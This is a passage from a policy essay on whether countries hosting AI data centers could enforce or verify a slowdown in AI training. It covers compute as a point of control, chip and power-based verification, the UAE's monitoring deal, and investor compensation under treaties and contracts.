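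But Burnham has not proposed a limit on training or compute, and all three of those measures could coexist with rapid scaling. The prime minister also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A government might choose that order because it feared losing data centers or because it thought Britain was too small to restrain American labs alone, and the public evidence is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

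### What a host country could stop or check

A state that hosts compute can cut off the power, refuse permits or ban certain uses. This gives it control over the machines, but often little over the lab that uses them. OpenAI's leased campus in Ohio alone has eight times the planned capacity of Stargate UAE. If the Emirates banned training, OpenAI could train in Ohio and use Abu Dhabi to serve customers, as the two governments already intended.

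Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and American export rules apply to many of the others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is a useful point of control because large clusters are easy to detect, regulators can count chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. Other host countries would therefore find it hard to impose a slowdown that Washington opposed, but far fewer of them would need to join if Washington supported it.

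Hosting also helps with verification. Inspectors could count the chips in a building and compare its power use with what the lab reported. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter method, in which chips occasionally record the state of the model they are training and inspectors check those records against the lab's account. Measuring power alone would reveal much less, because reinforcement learning could look like serving customers.

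The UAE has already accepted some foreign monitoring. An American official told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in violation of export rules. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that the State Department tied further chip sales to “demonstrable security compliance” in April. The system tracks who has access rather than how capable a model is becoming, so it could not verify a pause in its current form. But it is a precedent for a country letting a foreign government monitor its largest data centers, and it gives most of the information to Washington rather than Abu Dhabi.

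### Whether investors could demand compensation

A government that ordered a slowdown might face claims under investment treaties, which let foreign companies sue a state before an international tribunal. OpenAI could use few such treaties. The United States has none that allow these suits against the Emirates, Britain, Norway or India, though its trade agreement with South Korea does allow them. Other partners might have better options, such as SoftBank, which might be able to use Japan's treaty with the Emirates if it has invested in the project there.

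Even where a treaty applies, a limit on training would probably not require compensation. Tribunals usually treat a regulation as a taking of property only if it destroys most of the investment's value, and a data center that can still serve customers keeps much of its value. Under the Korean agreement, fair rules to protect public safety are takings only in rare circumstances, and there is an exception for national security. An order to close a data center completely would be more likely to require compensation.

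Specific promises could strengthen an investor's claim. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost its claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive. The tribunal held that a fair regulation for a public purpose was not a taking unless the government had specifically committed to the investor that it would not regulate. A signed promise of power, permits and freedom to train AI models for 20 years might count as such a commitment, but a vague memorandum would be unlikely to.

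Germany's exit from nuclear power shows what a broader shutdown can cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its reactors to close early, and the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a treaty claim. Germany's own constitutional court also required some compensation, so the pressure to pay did not come only from the treaty. Germany continued the phase-out despite the prospect of paying, and in 2021 it settled with four power companies for about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall.

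American courts could also hold the United States liable for breaking its own contracts. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Congress had changed accounting rules that regulators had promised savings banks they could use. The Supreme Court found that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had to pay for breaking the promise. A federal lease or guarantee for an AI data center could avoid that liability by stating that the company bears the cost of any later limit on training.
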